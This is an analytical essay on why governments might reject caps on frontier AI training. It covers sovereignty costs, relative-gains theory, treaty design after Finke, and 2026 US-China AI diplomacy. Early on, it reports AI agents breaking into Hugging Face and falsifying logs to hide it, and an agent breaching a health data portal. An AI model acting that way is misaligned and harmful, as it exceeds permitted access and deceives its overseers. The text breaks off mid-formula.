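# Relative-gains fears and sovereignty costs as obstacles to limits on frontier AI development

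## What a limit on frontier AI development would ask of a state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer without being designed separately for each task. A few companies build these systems, and since about 2023 researchers have proposed that governments agree to slow this work. A development limit is a rule that does so by capping or halting the building of more capable AI, wherever it is built and whatever its intended use.

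A government might refuse a limit on frontier AI development for two reasons. It may object to letting outsiders monitor its most valuable technology and have a say over it, or it may fear that the limit will leave a rival ahead. Both objections depend on what the limit would require of the state that signs it.

The main worry behind most proposals is loss of control, which means AI systems acting beyond their developers' ability to correct them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists other reasons why states might want a limit, including military AI and a failure of deterrence, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and notes that signatories could agree on the limit while disagreeing about the reason for it. Loss of control leads most directly to a rule about building AI systems, because the risk comes from building them at all. Sheehan (2026), in *A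 Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that even the leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. He thinks both countries should test for several abilities, including a model's ability to deliberately evade its human operator.

Mild versions of the harms that limits are meant to prevent have already happened. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The agents were built with models from the American company OpenAI. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. People discovered these break-ins, but the proposed limits address much larger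 harms, including, at the extreme, human extinction.

### What a cap on training computation would restrict

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text and other data through it on specialised chips, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve the output. Training computation is the total number of arithmetical operations this takes. It is an obvious thing to cap because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because it depends on chips and time, which a government can count.

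Some invented round numbers show how a cap would bite. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, and plans to train a model for 10^7 seconds, which is a little under four months. The run takes

10^5 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 10^27 operations.

Now a treaty sets the cap at 10^26. The company may use all its chips for about twelve days, or a tenth of them for the full four months. It may not carry out its planned run, even if it has paid for the chips and electricity and its purpose is benign.

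A cap like this slows development without stopping it. Finke, who uses an upper limit on training computation as his working model, says AI would keep improving even if the limit were below what companies commonly use, because training data and algorithms also improve. In the example, a new method that got the same result with a tenth of the operations would cancel the cap's effect. The signatories would therefore have to accept continued, slower progress or keep lowering the cap. A cap on training also doesn't restrict the use of existing models, which companies could keep selling and armies could keep using.

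The cap can also rise. Finke imagines signatories raising it in steps as they become satisfied that the risks have fallen, until it is so high that the agreement has in effect ended. He expects them to insist on being able to withdraw before then, since a state's view of the risks and benefits of AI may change faster than its view of most other treaty subjects.

A government would have to know which data centres on its territory could carry out a forbidden training run. It would have to stop its own companies from starting one, probably over their loud objections, and hold its military and intelligence laboratories to the same limit. Because a development limit needs the signatures of the states that can build frontier AI, it restricts those states' own programmes, whereas a rule against terrorist misuse mostly restricts people they already want to stop.

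That difference may explain the order of the steps that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for checking one another's commitments. Few governments would give up much by signing the small agreements, but the checks would require states to begin opening their own facilities.

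This kind of checking is called verification, and it is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are obeying it. A training cap badly needs verification because a forbidden run uses the same chips in the same buildings as a permitted one, and a state that secretly broke the cap could gain the lead that the others had given up. Sheehan remarked of much looser exchanges that if Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans cannot simply take their word for it, and this applies with more force to a cap.

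There would also be little to compel an unwilling great power to comply. Finke mentions schemes in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key, but he does not assume that anyone will have built one. Without such a scheme, a great power's main reason to comply would be the damage to its reputation if others caught it cheating, which matters only if they have some chance of catching it.

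States have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a degree of control by an international body that Finke calls unprecedented for its time. He attributes this to how strongly governments believed in the danger of nuclear war. His analysis assumes that signatories would come to see AI the same way, and he defends this partly by arguing that any state willing to negotiate a limit would probably hold that belief already. The assumption is reasonable for a paper about how an agreement should end, but it leaves open whether governments will get as far as negotiating one.

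### Who is at the frontier

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, and a development limit without both of them would achieve little in practice. Finke, citing Emberson (2026), puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and he uses this figure on the assumption that existing trends continue. The estimate dates from the first part of 2026, so it may not reflect the gap at the end of that year.

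The fastest build of a frontier data centre took around four months, according to construction figures that Finke quotes. A follower that already had the chips could therefore build a new one well within the leader's seven-month margin. VOA quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, who describes the American advantage as real but small enough for China to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation.

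The gap looks wider in hardware. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending his government's export controls at the time, so his estimate of the gap should be treated with caution. Still, a hardware gap is consistent with Sheehan's observation that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power. A state can be months behind in models and much further behind in the hardware that trains them, and a cap on training computation limits how that hardware may be used.

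### Where the diplomacy stands

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, their governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September, shortly before the Washington summit, as part of the existing trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Roytburg reports that the American side proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

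The summit turned that proposal into something like a commitment. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments established a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

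The channel would give the American and Chinese governments a quick way to assure each other that they were not under attack if one country's AI agent accidentally entered the other's infrastructure. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to settle on a threshold for passing those reports on. Even if the channel worked fully, it would only require a state to contact the other government about an incident, and the state's laboratories could continue their work as before.

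Expectations for Trump and Xi's November meeting were modest. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on the 10th Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and creating a direct line for alerts. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on the 19th, Xi called for coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The next day Trump, who had until then insisted that regulation would help China win, announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) adds that he did not say what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

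Bessent said the talks also produced an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. The claim rests on his word, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent also said that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that earlier that week his government had tightened its controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

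The formal round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, described it as upcoming. It remains unclear whether the round took place that day and what it produced.

Nothing the two governments had announced by the end of the Shenzhen summit would limit AI development. They had agreed to talk, to warn each other and, if Bessent is right, to keep a person involved in major military decisions, but not to cap training runs or stop companies from building more capable models. The promised guardrails could in principle include such a rule, but informed observers doubt they will. Sheehan wrote in July that binding agreements with real enforcement were probably not possible for the time being. Kyle Chan of the Brookings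 Institution, quoted before the Shenzhen meeting in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The two objections

Governments asked to accept a real limit on frontier AI development could raise two objections. The first concerns sovereignty costs. By accepting the limit, a state loses some of its freedom of decision, its authority and its privacy from outsiders, regardless of what its rivals gain. The second concerns relative gains. Even if the limit makes both states safer, it might improve a rival's relative position, either because the rival cheats or because the rule happens to suit it.

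Suppose a town proposes that two bakers on the same street stop baking at noon and accept inspections. Both would save fuel, sleep more and keep enough customers to come out ahead. The first baker refuses because she doesn't want the town setting her hours or a stranger in her kitchen, and she would refuse even if hers were the only bakery for miles. The second doesn't mind the inspector, but he fears that the first baker will keep baking in secret, or that her bigger oven will help her cope with the shorter day better than he does. He would readily agree if her shop closed for good. While it stays open, he will want frequent inspections, which she strongly opposes.

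## Sovereignty costs: what a state gives up by accepting outside limits

If the US Congress banned training runs above 10^26 operations, American companies would lose the same runs as under a treaty with the same cap. But the United States would lose no sovereignty, because Congress could repeal the law at any time, and no foreign government would have a say in how it was interpreted or a right to check that companies obeyed it. Under a treaty, the United States would give up some of this control, and that loss is the sovereignty cost.

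A state's objection to an outside limit is about sovereignty costs if it would remain even without a rival. If only one state could build frontier AI and no other could catch up, that state might still slow down for fear of losing control of its systems. If it would pass its own law capping development but refuse to put the same cap into a treaty, it objects to the sovereignty costs. If its objection would disappear without a rival, it is worried about relative gains. This test defines the two motives, but nobody can use it to tell which one a real government has, because the governments in question do have rivals.

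The standard definition is broader. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, quotes it from a 2000 article on hard and soft law by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who treat sovereignty costs as a range. At the low end, a state merely gets a different outcome on some issue than it otherwise would have. Further along, it loses authority over a whole area of policy, and at the far end the agreement cuts into its sovereignty more deeply. Hathaway objects that the low end would count any event that changed what a state did as a cost to its sovereignty. She prefers a definition based on lost autonomy, and the example of Congress supports her, because a country whose own legislature cancels a training run gets a different outcome but is as independent as before.

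### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, place legal agreements on three scales that show where sovereignty costs come from. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that others may judge their conduct under international law. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must, may and may not do. Delegation is how much authority they give third parties to apply and interpret the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

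Agreements vary separately in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they delegate. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise but delegated little. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe, was fairly precise but expressly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues observe that states often choose such softer forms where they disagree about the rules and guard their autonomy closely. The announcements Washington and Beijing have made on AI so far are even softer.

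None of the scales measures how much a state must change to comply with a rule. Kal Raustiala, a scholar of international law, points out that some agreements require deep changes of policy while others ratify what states already do. A binding and precise cap of 10^30 operations per training run would hardly constrain a government today, but the same treaty with a cap of 10^26 could force one of its companies to cancel a run planned for next month.

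### What a training cap would cost

The most obvious loss is the freedom to decide. If a government bound by a treaty wanted to exempt an urgent project, such as a model for defending its networks, it would have to persuade the other parties or violate the treaty. Precise wording constrains the government further because it can't interpret the rule to suit itself, though it also gives the government some protection from outsiders' interpretations.

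Even a cap written as a single number would need someone to interpret it. Say a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and three months later trains the same model further with another 6 × 10^25. Each run is below a cap of 10^26, but together they exceed it. If each government decides such cases for its own companies, the treaty delegates no authority to outsiders. If an international body decides them, it has authority over what a private company in California or Hangzhou may do with its own computers. The United States, which has publicly rejected global governance of AI, would probably find this hard to accept.

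A state would give up more sovereignty by letting others change the cap than by accepting a fixed one. Better algorithms keep weakening a cap, so the parties may need to lower it from time to time, and a treaty that required everyone's consent each time could stall. Hathaway notes that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, instead lets two-thirds of its members change which substances it controls and by how much, and the change binds the members who voted against it. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let other governments tighten the limit on a state's most valuable industry over its objection.

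A state that admits inspectors gives up its privacy, which the three scales capture poorly. States can accept inspection without delegating anything to a third party. Under START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile sites. A foreign inspector is an intrusion whether he works for an international agency or for the other side. For arms control, Hathaway therefore seems wrong to suggest that an agreement without delegation to an international institution probably imposes little or no sovereignty cost.

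Governments have resisted even a few inspections. Chayes (2021) recalls that the Soviet Union opposed an American demand for seven on-site inspections under a ban on all nuclear tests. The treaty that the two countries signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, and it delegated almost no authority. The refusal alone doesn't show that the Soviet Union was guarding its sovereignty, since it might also have feared that inspectors would learn military secrets. To verify a training cap, inspectors would want to enter data centres, including any that served the armed forces, and find out what the chips were doing.

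A state may also change its mind about the danger after it has signed. The United States did so repeatedly over the Paris Agreement on climate change. As Finke recounts, it gave notice soon after the agreement took effect, left once the terms allowed, rejoined, and four years later gave notice again. In 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. President George W. Bush said the treaty stopped his government from developing protection against a new threat, missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. His stated objection therefore didn't depend on Russia pulling ahead.

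A training cap could bind a government in the same way. Its scientists might conclude that the risk of losing control of AI was much smaller than they had thought, while the other parties disagreed. Or attacks with existing models, which the cap would still allow, might convince the government that it needed a stronger model for defence.

### Does consent remove the cost?

Hathaway argues that it is misleading to describe signing a treaty as a loss of sovereignty, because states sign voluntarily and making binding promises is one of the things sovereign states do. She adds that states can usually take back the authority they have granted, so an international body controls them only while they allow it to. Because members of the World Trade Organization may leave, for example, she thinks it wrong to say that they have suffered a meaningful loss of sovereignty.

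The argument is a good response to the view that every treaty surrenders sovereignty. But Hathaway also gives several reasons why a state that consents to a treaty may later lose control.

The people who consent to an international limit may not be the people who normally make the law. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate but no vote in the House of Representatives, and the president can make some agreements without Congress. A president who couldn't get a training cap past Congress and the AI companies might seek one through an agreement with Beijing instead. Hathaway blames this problem on domestic law and thinks a country can fix it by putting international agreements through the same process as ordinary legislation.

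A problem that is harder to fix is that an institution may use its authority in ways its founders never expected. The European Court of Justice ruled that European law takes priority over national law and that individuals can rely on European law in their national courts, although the founding treaty provided for neither. On the account that Hathaway follows, which other scholars dispute, the court did this against the declared opposition of member governments. States that create a court know that it will develop the law, and may want it to, but they can still be unpleasantly surprised by the direction it takes. An AI agency with the power to decide what counts as a training run might later decide that heavy use of an existing model counts too.

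Consent also means less when the alternative is bad enough. Hathaway cites the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, who argues that Mexico would have preferred no agreement at all, but joined the North American Free Trade Agreement because a deal between the United States and Canada had made staying outside worse. Smaller countries could be in the same position over AI. Finke expects the signatories of a limit to press other states to sign, and a country that buys its chips and models from those signatories would struggle to refuse.

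The consent objection is strongest where a state can leave the agreement in practice. Even then, a state that leaves regains the right to set its own rules but can't take back what foreign inspectors have learned.

### Does equal treatment lower the cost?

Whether equal treatment makes inspections easier to accept depends on what a government dislikes about them. Equal treatment offers nothing to a government that objects to foreign inspectors as such, because a visit to a data centre in Texas is no less intrusive when another team is visiting one in Shanghai. Other governments mainly object to being singled out, and identical duties would answer that complaint. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and requires inspections only of the rest. India, which never signed, has long called it discriminatory.

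The complaint of being singled out is hard to classify by the test of removing the rival. A state can only feel singled out in comparison with other states, but these needn't be rivals. A country might resent inspections from which a close ally was exempt, even though it had nothing to fear from the ally's AI. Its grievance would be about standing, which it makes sense to count as a sovereignty cost. When the exempt state is also a rival, resentment and fear will be very hard to separate.

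Rules that are worded equally for all states don't guarantee them equal control, either. Some changes to the World Trade Organization's rules formally need a consensus of all members, but Hathaway notes that the most powerful members often dominate the process, and others end up with changes they don't fully endorse. If a training cap could change only by consensus, the United States and China might well settle the new number between themselves and present it to everyone else, leaving a country such as Brazil with a formal say but little influence.

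### Remedies that need no inspection

The simplest way to reduce sovereignty costs is to narrow what a treaty covers. It could apply only to the largest training runs and exclude smaller models, research and the use of existing systems. Most companies would then never train a model large enough to be covered, and governments could regulate everything else as they pleased.

The parties can also limit how long the rule lasts and decide in advance what would loosen it, which is the main subject of Finke's study. He judges possible conditions for raising a cap by four qualities, in descending order of importance: how accurately the condition tracks the real level of risk, how much sovereignty it preserves, how easily the parties can verify that it holds, and whether it has a good precedent.

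Finke's ranking applies to conditions for relaxing a cap, and he based it on reasoning about what signatories would want, without surveying any governments. He expects signatories to care less about sovereignty the more they fear AI, so governments less frightened than he assumes would presumably care about it more than his ranking suggests.

His grades for the individual conditions show how the two leading qualities pull apart:

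| What would loosen or end the cap | Sovereignty preserved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | High | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project | Low | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties agree on later | High | Not graded |
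| No condition at all | Low | Medium |

No condition scores high on both. Progress in safety research comes closest, but someone has to judge it. Finke considers having a council of experts do so, but notes that a government might disagree with the council, perhaps because the government worried more about unemployment and the council more about rogue AI. He thinks the prospect of such disagreement would make states less likely to sign.

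He therefore recommends a five-year cap while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The organisation could only propose these conditions. If the parties hadn't agreed on them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two more years or let it end. Governments would therefore keep the final decision, but they would be accepting the cap before knowing what it would take to lift it.

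Finke also includes a right to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the figure on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre allows 12 months, but builders have completed a frontier facility in about four. If the treaty required a year's notice and the outsider finished in four months, a signatory that gave notice as soon as construction began would still have to obey the cap for eight months after the outsider could start training. With four months' notice, the cap would stop binding the signatory when the new centre opened.

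The four-month figure would need revising if construction became faster, and Finke says it also assumes that signatories can't reliably predict or prevent such a build-up. Four months is fairly short. It falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites, and START required six months.

Finke gives withdrawal his top grade for sovereignty, but he includes it because of possible competitors. He writes that he would recommend no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A government worried only about sovereignty would still want one, in case it changed its mind about the danger. Both motives can justify a withdrawal clause, but they would lead to different terms. A four-month wait makes sense for a state trying to keep pace with a competitor. A state concerned only with sovereignty might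 accept a longer wait, provided that it alone decided whether its reasons for leaving were good enough.

The last remedy is to leave enforcement to national authorities. Each government would write the cap into its own law, license large training runs and punish violators. Abbott and colleagues count authority given to domestic courts and agencies as delegation, so such a cap could rank as highly legalised even if no foreign official had power over a company. Pollution regulation in the United States already works this way, where Congress can set a limit, an agency enforces it and the courts interpret it.

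### What these remedies cost

National enforcement requires each government to trust the other's regulator, which may answer to the same leaders who want the forbidden model. Less intrusive monitoring technology might eventually reduce this problem. Experience with other weapons suggests that outsiders can help without having great power. William Lippert scored agreements on conventional arms since the First World War for how much they delegated. Success was only weakly related to the overall score but strongly related to the involvement of international organisations or third-party states. States that already got on well may have been readier to involve others, so the correlation doesn't prove that the outsiders caused the success. Still, a reluctant government has some reason to think it could admit an international organisation without handing over wide powers.

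Guzman (2003) lists formal treaties, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as ways for states to make their promises more credible. Each gives a state more to lose by breaking its promise. Much the same features create sovereignty costs, since a formal treaty binds the state, compulsory settlement gives authority to outsiders, and monitoring lets them look inside. A state that removes these features to protect its own freedom also makes it easier for its rival to break the agreement.

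A right to leave has this effect even if nobody cheats. In the earlier example, a company with 100,000 chips wants to carry out a run of 10^27 operations. If its government gives notice on 1 January, the company can spend four months preparing its data and hardware, all of which a cap on training permits. It then starts the run on 1 May and finishes in late August. The other party has had four months' warning and can also start a run on 1 May, but only if it has kept enough chips and engineers ready. If it trusted the treaty and let its companies turn to other work, it will start late.

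Each side can foresee this, so each has a reason to stay ready to leave. Finke sees a similar danger in fixed terms, because developers who expect a cap to lapse can spend its last months preparing for larger runs. He suggests that the treaty might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. The treaty would then limit what governments may build as well as what they may train.

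## Relative gains: the fear that a limit leaves a rival ahead

A state's main reason to keep chips ready for the end of a treaty is the fear that a rival might get ahead when it ends. A government with this fear might accept inspectors and binding rules but still refuse a cap on training, because it expects the agreement to leave it weaker than its rival. International relations scholars debated this fear decades before frontier AI existed.

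### From Waltz to Grieco

The idea belongs to realism, a school of thought that explains the conduct of states by their insecurity. No authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when two insecure states could both gain by cooperating, each has to ask which of them would gain more. In his example, which Grieco (1988) quotes in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, two states split the gain two to one, and the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz added that this fear doesn't require either state to be hostile at the time, because neither can be sure what the other will want later.

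Grieco argued that a state may turn down an agreement that would bring it large benefits if its partner would benefit more. He was responding to scholars who believed that international institutions could help states cooperate by exposing cheats. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind but don't necessarily want to get ahead. The difference matters for AI because two states can settle on equal terms if they only fear falling behind, but not if each insists on a lead.

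Some of his examples come from countries on good terms with each other. He cites studies suggesting that a plan for European monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. Norway came to accept Scandinavian trade cooperation as it grew more confident of getting a satisfactory share of the gains from trade with Sweden.

### The arithmetic of a gap

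Grieco put his argument into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces in slightly different notation:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains from an agreement, W is what its rival gains, and U is how much the state values the agreement after comparing the two. The state's sensitivity to the gap is k, and a state with a k of zero would care only about its own gain. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. He did not make clear how low U must fall before a state refuses an agreement, so Lieshout assumes that it refuses when U is below zero.

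Suppose, purely for illustration, that a limit on frontier AI is worth 6 to the leader, the state that is ahead, and 10 to the follower, the state trying to catch up. Both would be better off than without a limit. The leader's valuation is

U = 6 − k(10 − 6) = 6 − 4k.

The leader values the limit at 2 and signs if k is 1, but values it at −2 and refuses if k is 2. It is indifferent when k is 1.5. The formula counts a gap in a state's favour as a benefit, so the follower values the limit at 10 + 4k and becomes keener as k rises.

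If the follower transfers 2 to the leader, each gains 8, the gap disappears, and the leader's valuation is 8 at any k. A smaller transfer may be enough. If k is 2, a transfer of 0.4 raises the leader's valuation from −2 to zero, and the leader would sign for anything more. It is harder to determine what a government could actually transfer and whether doing so would strengthen the receiver too much.

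Suppose the leader also assigns a sovereignty cost of 9 to admitting foreign inspectors and accepting a rule it cannot change alone. Its valuation falls from 8 to −1 and it refuses, although the gap is zero. The 9 has to stay outside the brackets, because subtracting it from the leader's V would create a gap of 9 in the follower's favour and make an objection to inspectors look like fear of a rival. The inspectors do not make the leader weaker than the follower unless they leave with secrets.

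The follower could offer a larger transfer to offset the leader's sovereignty cost. If it gave 3 instead of 2, the leader would gain 9, enough to cover the cost, and would sign. But the follower would keep only 7, and by the same formula it would refuse if its own k were above 3.5. Compensating one side for lost sovereignty can therefore give the other side a relative-gains objection.

Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula allows some agreements that his stated rule forbids. If a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60, the rule says the state refuses because its partner gains more. With a k of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout considers this a flaw in the formula as a representation of realism, but the formula seems more believable than the rule, because few governments would turn down every agreement in which someone else did slightly better.

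Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco neglects what would happen without an agreement. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. For frontier AI, the common enemy would be a system that neither government could control. If both governments believed that the limit would also spare them a disaster, and each valued this at 20, their gains would be 26 and 30. The gap would still be 4, but the leader would refuse only if k were above 6.5. The leader's fear of AI can therefore outweigh its fear of a rival without reducing it. But a leader that trusts its own companies to control their systems would add nothing to its original gain of 6.

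### Cheating and uneven effects

A government may expect a limit to leave it behind, either because its rival will secretly break the limit or because the limit will favour the rival even if everyone obeys. Scholars in Grieco's debate usually used the term "relative gains" only for uneven effects and treated cheating as a separate obstacle. For frontier AI it makes sense to count both, because a government's main fear about a cheating rival would be that the rival would pull ahead. Monitoring can reassure a government about cheating, but it doesn't make uneven terms fairer.

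Who benefits from a freeze depends on how the treaty defines it. If the treaty halted all new training, the follower would object because it could not train models as good as the leader's, and the seven-month American lead that Finke cites could last as long as the halt. If the treaty instead capped each run at 10^26 operations, a leader planning a run of 10^27 would have to cancel it, while a follower whose largest run so far was 5 × 10^25 could still do one twice that size. The leader would object because the follower could catch up without breaking any rule.

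The cap would not remove all of the follower's worries, because a leader with more chips could run more copies of its existing models while the cap lasts and start larger training runs sooner when it ends. The follower might conclude that the cap would let it catch up only temporarily.

Leaders and followers would also fear different kinds of cheating. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the follower has 20,000 of the same chips. Each hides a tenth of its chips and uses them for a secret run at twice the cap. The leader would finish in about seven and a half months and the follower in a little over three years, so the follower has good reason to fear the leader's hardware. The leader may fear the follower's secrecy more, especially if the follower is a closed society that could hide far more than a tenth of its chips. A single successful run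 by the follower could erase the leader's lead of a few months, which the leader had stopped its own companies from extending.

### Two states or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that relative gains are a serious obstacle between two states but matter less as the number of competitors grows. To see one way this could happen, suppose a third state is added to the example, stays outside the agreement and gains nothing. The leader compares its own gain of 6 with the average gain of its two rivals, which is 5, so its valuation is now 6 + k. It gains less than the follower but more than the third state, and caring about its relative position makes it keener to sign.

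Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) later debated the point in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, in which even Snidal agreed that relative gains impede cooperation. A limit needs both the United States and China, and neither can easily make up for falling behind the other by moving ahead of, say, France. Third states might make the problem worse. In the three-state example, the members of the agreement grow stronger than the outsider, but the members of an AI treaty would hold themselves back and lose ground to any outsider that kept building. Finke's withdrawal clause responds to this danger.

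Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states are not already in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Fear of losing control of AI could change the payoffs so that two governments are no longer in one. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each state and a joint race is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worth less than joint restraint because even the winner might lose control of what it built. Each government would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

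A strong enough concern for relative gains would undo this. The state that races alone ends up 2 ahead of its rival, so by Grieco's formula it values the outcome at 2 + 2k. When k is above 1, this exceeds the 4 from joint restraint, and the two states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A shared fear of AI therefore helps most where the two governments fear each other only moderately.

### When a rival could use the gap

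Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, although Grieco's k can make it look like a fixed trait. On this view, a gap matters when a rival could turn it into force, and a state can concentrate on its own gains where force is not a realistic option. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), citing Powell's later work, argues that scholars should explain how much a state worries about relative gains rather than assume it. One possible explanation is whether attacking is easier than defending.

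In the example, k might come from the leader's fear of how the follower could use the gap. Suppose the leader believes that the gap of 4 would give the follower a probability p of later defeating or coercing it, and that it would lose 100 if that happened. The agreement is then worth 6 − 100p to the leader, which refuses if p is above 6 per cent. At exactly 6 per cent, the expected loss is 6, the same as with a k of 1.5. If the follower had no way of using the gap, both p and k would be zero.

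In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. One possible source is status, since a government might hate to lose first place in AI even if it felt perfectly safe.

Whether frontier AI meets Powell's condition depends on what it could do in a conflict. A state with much better AI might break into its rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them, or develop new weapons more quickly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can already attack computers without being told to, but disarming a nuclear power would be far harder than breaking into a company. The United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so either would have to be extremely confident of preventing the other's retaliation before it relied on an AI advantage in war. It is uncertain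 whether AI will ever justify such confidence. But the leader in the example refused at a probability of just over 6 per cent, so a government could reject a limit because of a decisive advantage it thought unlikely.

Lieshout argues that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps. This hardly applies here, because the two countries' models are only months apart.

The possibility of a decisive advantage also makes having no limit more dangerous. With a lead of a few months, the United States cannot be sure of winning a race, and losing would expose it to the same coercion it fears from a bad treaty. If its government put China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage at 15 per cent without a limit and 10 per cent with one, it would expect the limit to make the country safer from China, even if China benefited more. It would expect the opposite if the percentages were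 reversed. Under Powell's condition a government should care about relative power, and that concern can be a reason to sign.

Racing for purely defensive reasons is also risky. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes how states that arm to deter one another become less content with the status quo, which makes them more threatening to each other and encourages further arming. A government that rejects a limit should therefore not assume its present situation will continue.

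### Holding out for better terms

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that scholars have often mistaken ordinary bargaining for fear of relative gains. He defines a relative-gains problem as a case where no division of the benefits is acceptable to both states, because each division leaves at least one afraid that the other will use its added strength against it. This can happen only if the states can neither credibly promise not to exploit a future advantage nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power.

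In the example of 6 and 10, a transfer of 2 gives both states the same gain and removes the objection. By Fearon's standard, the example therefore contains a bargaining problem rather than a relative-gains problem. If k is 2 for both states, the leader will accept any transfer above 0.4, and the follower would give up to 3.6 before preferring no agreement. They could argue over the amount for years. An observer who saw the leader reject a transfer of 1 might conclude that it feared the follower, when it was holding out for 3.

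Fearon models such talks as a contest of endurance. Two states each hold out for the version of a treaty that they prefer, and both bear the cost of having no agreement until one gives way. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

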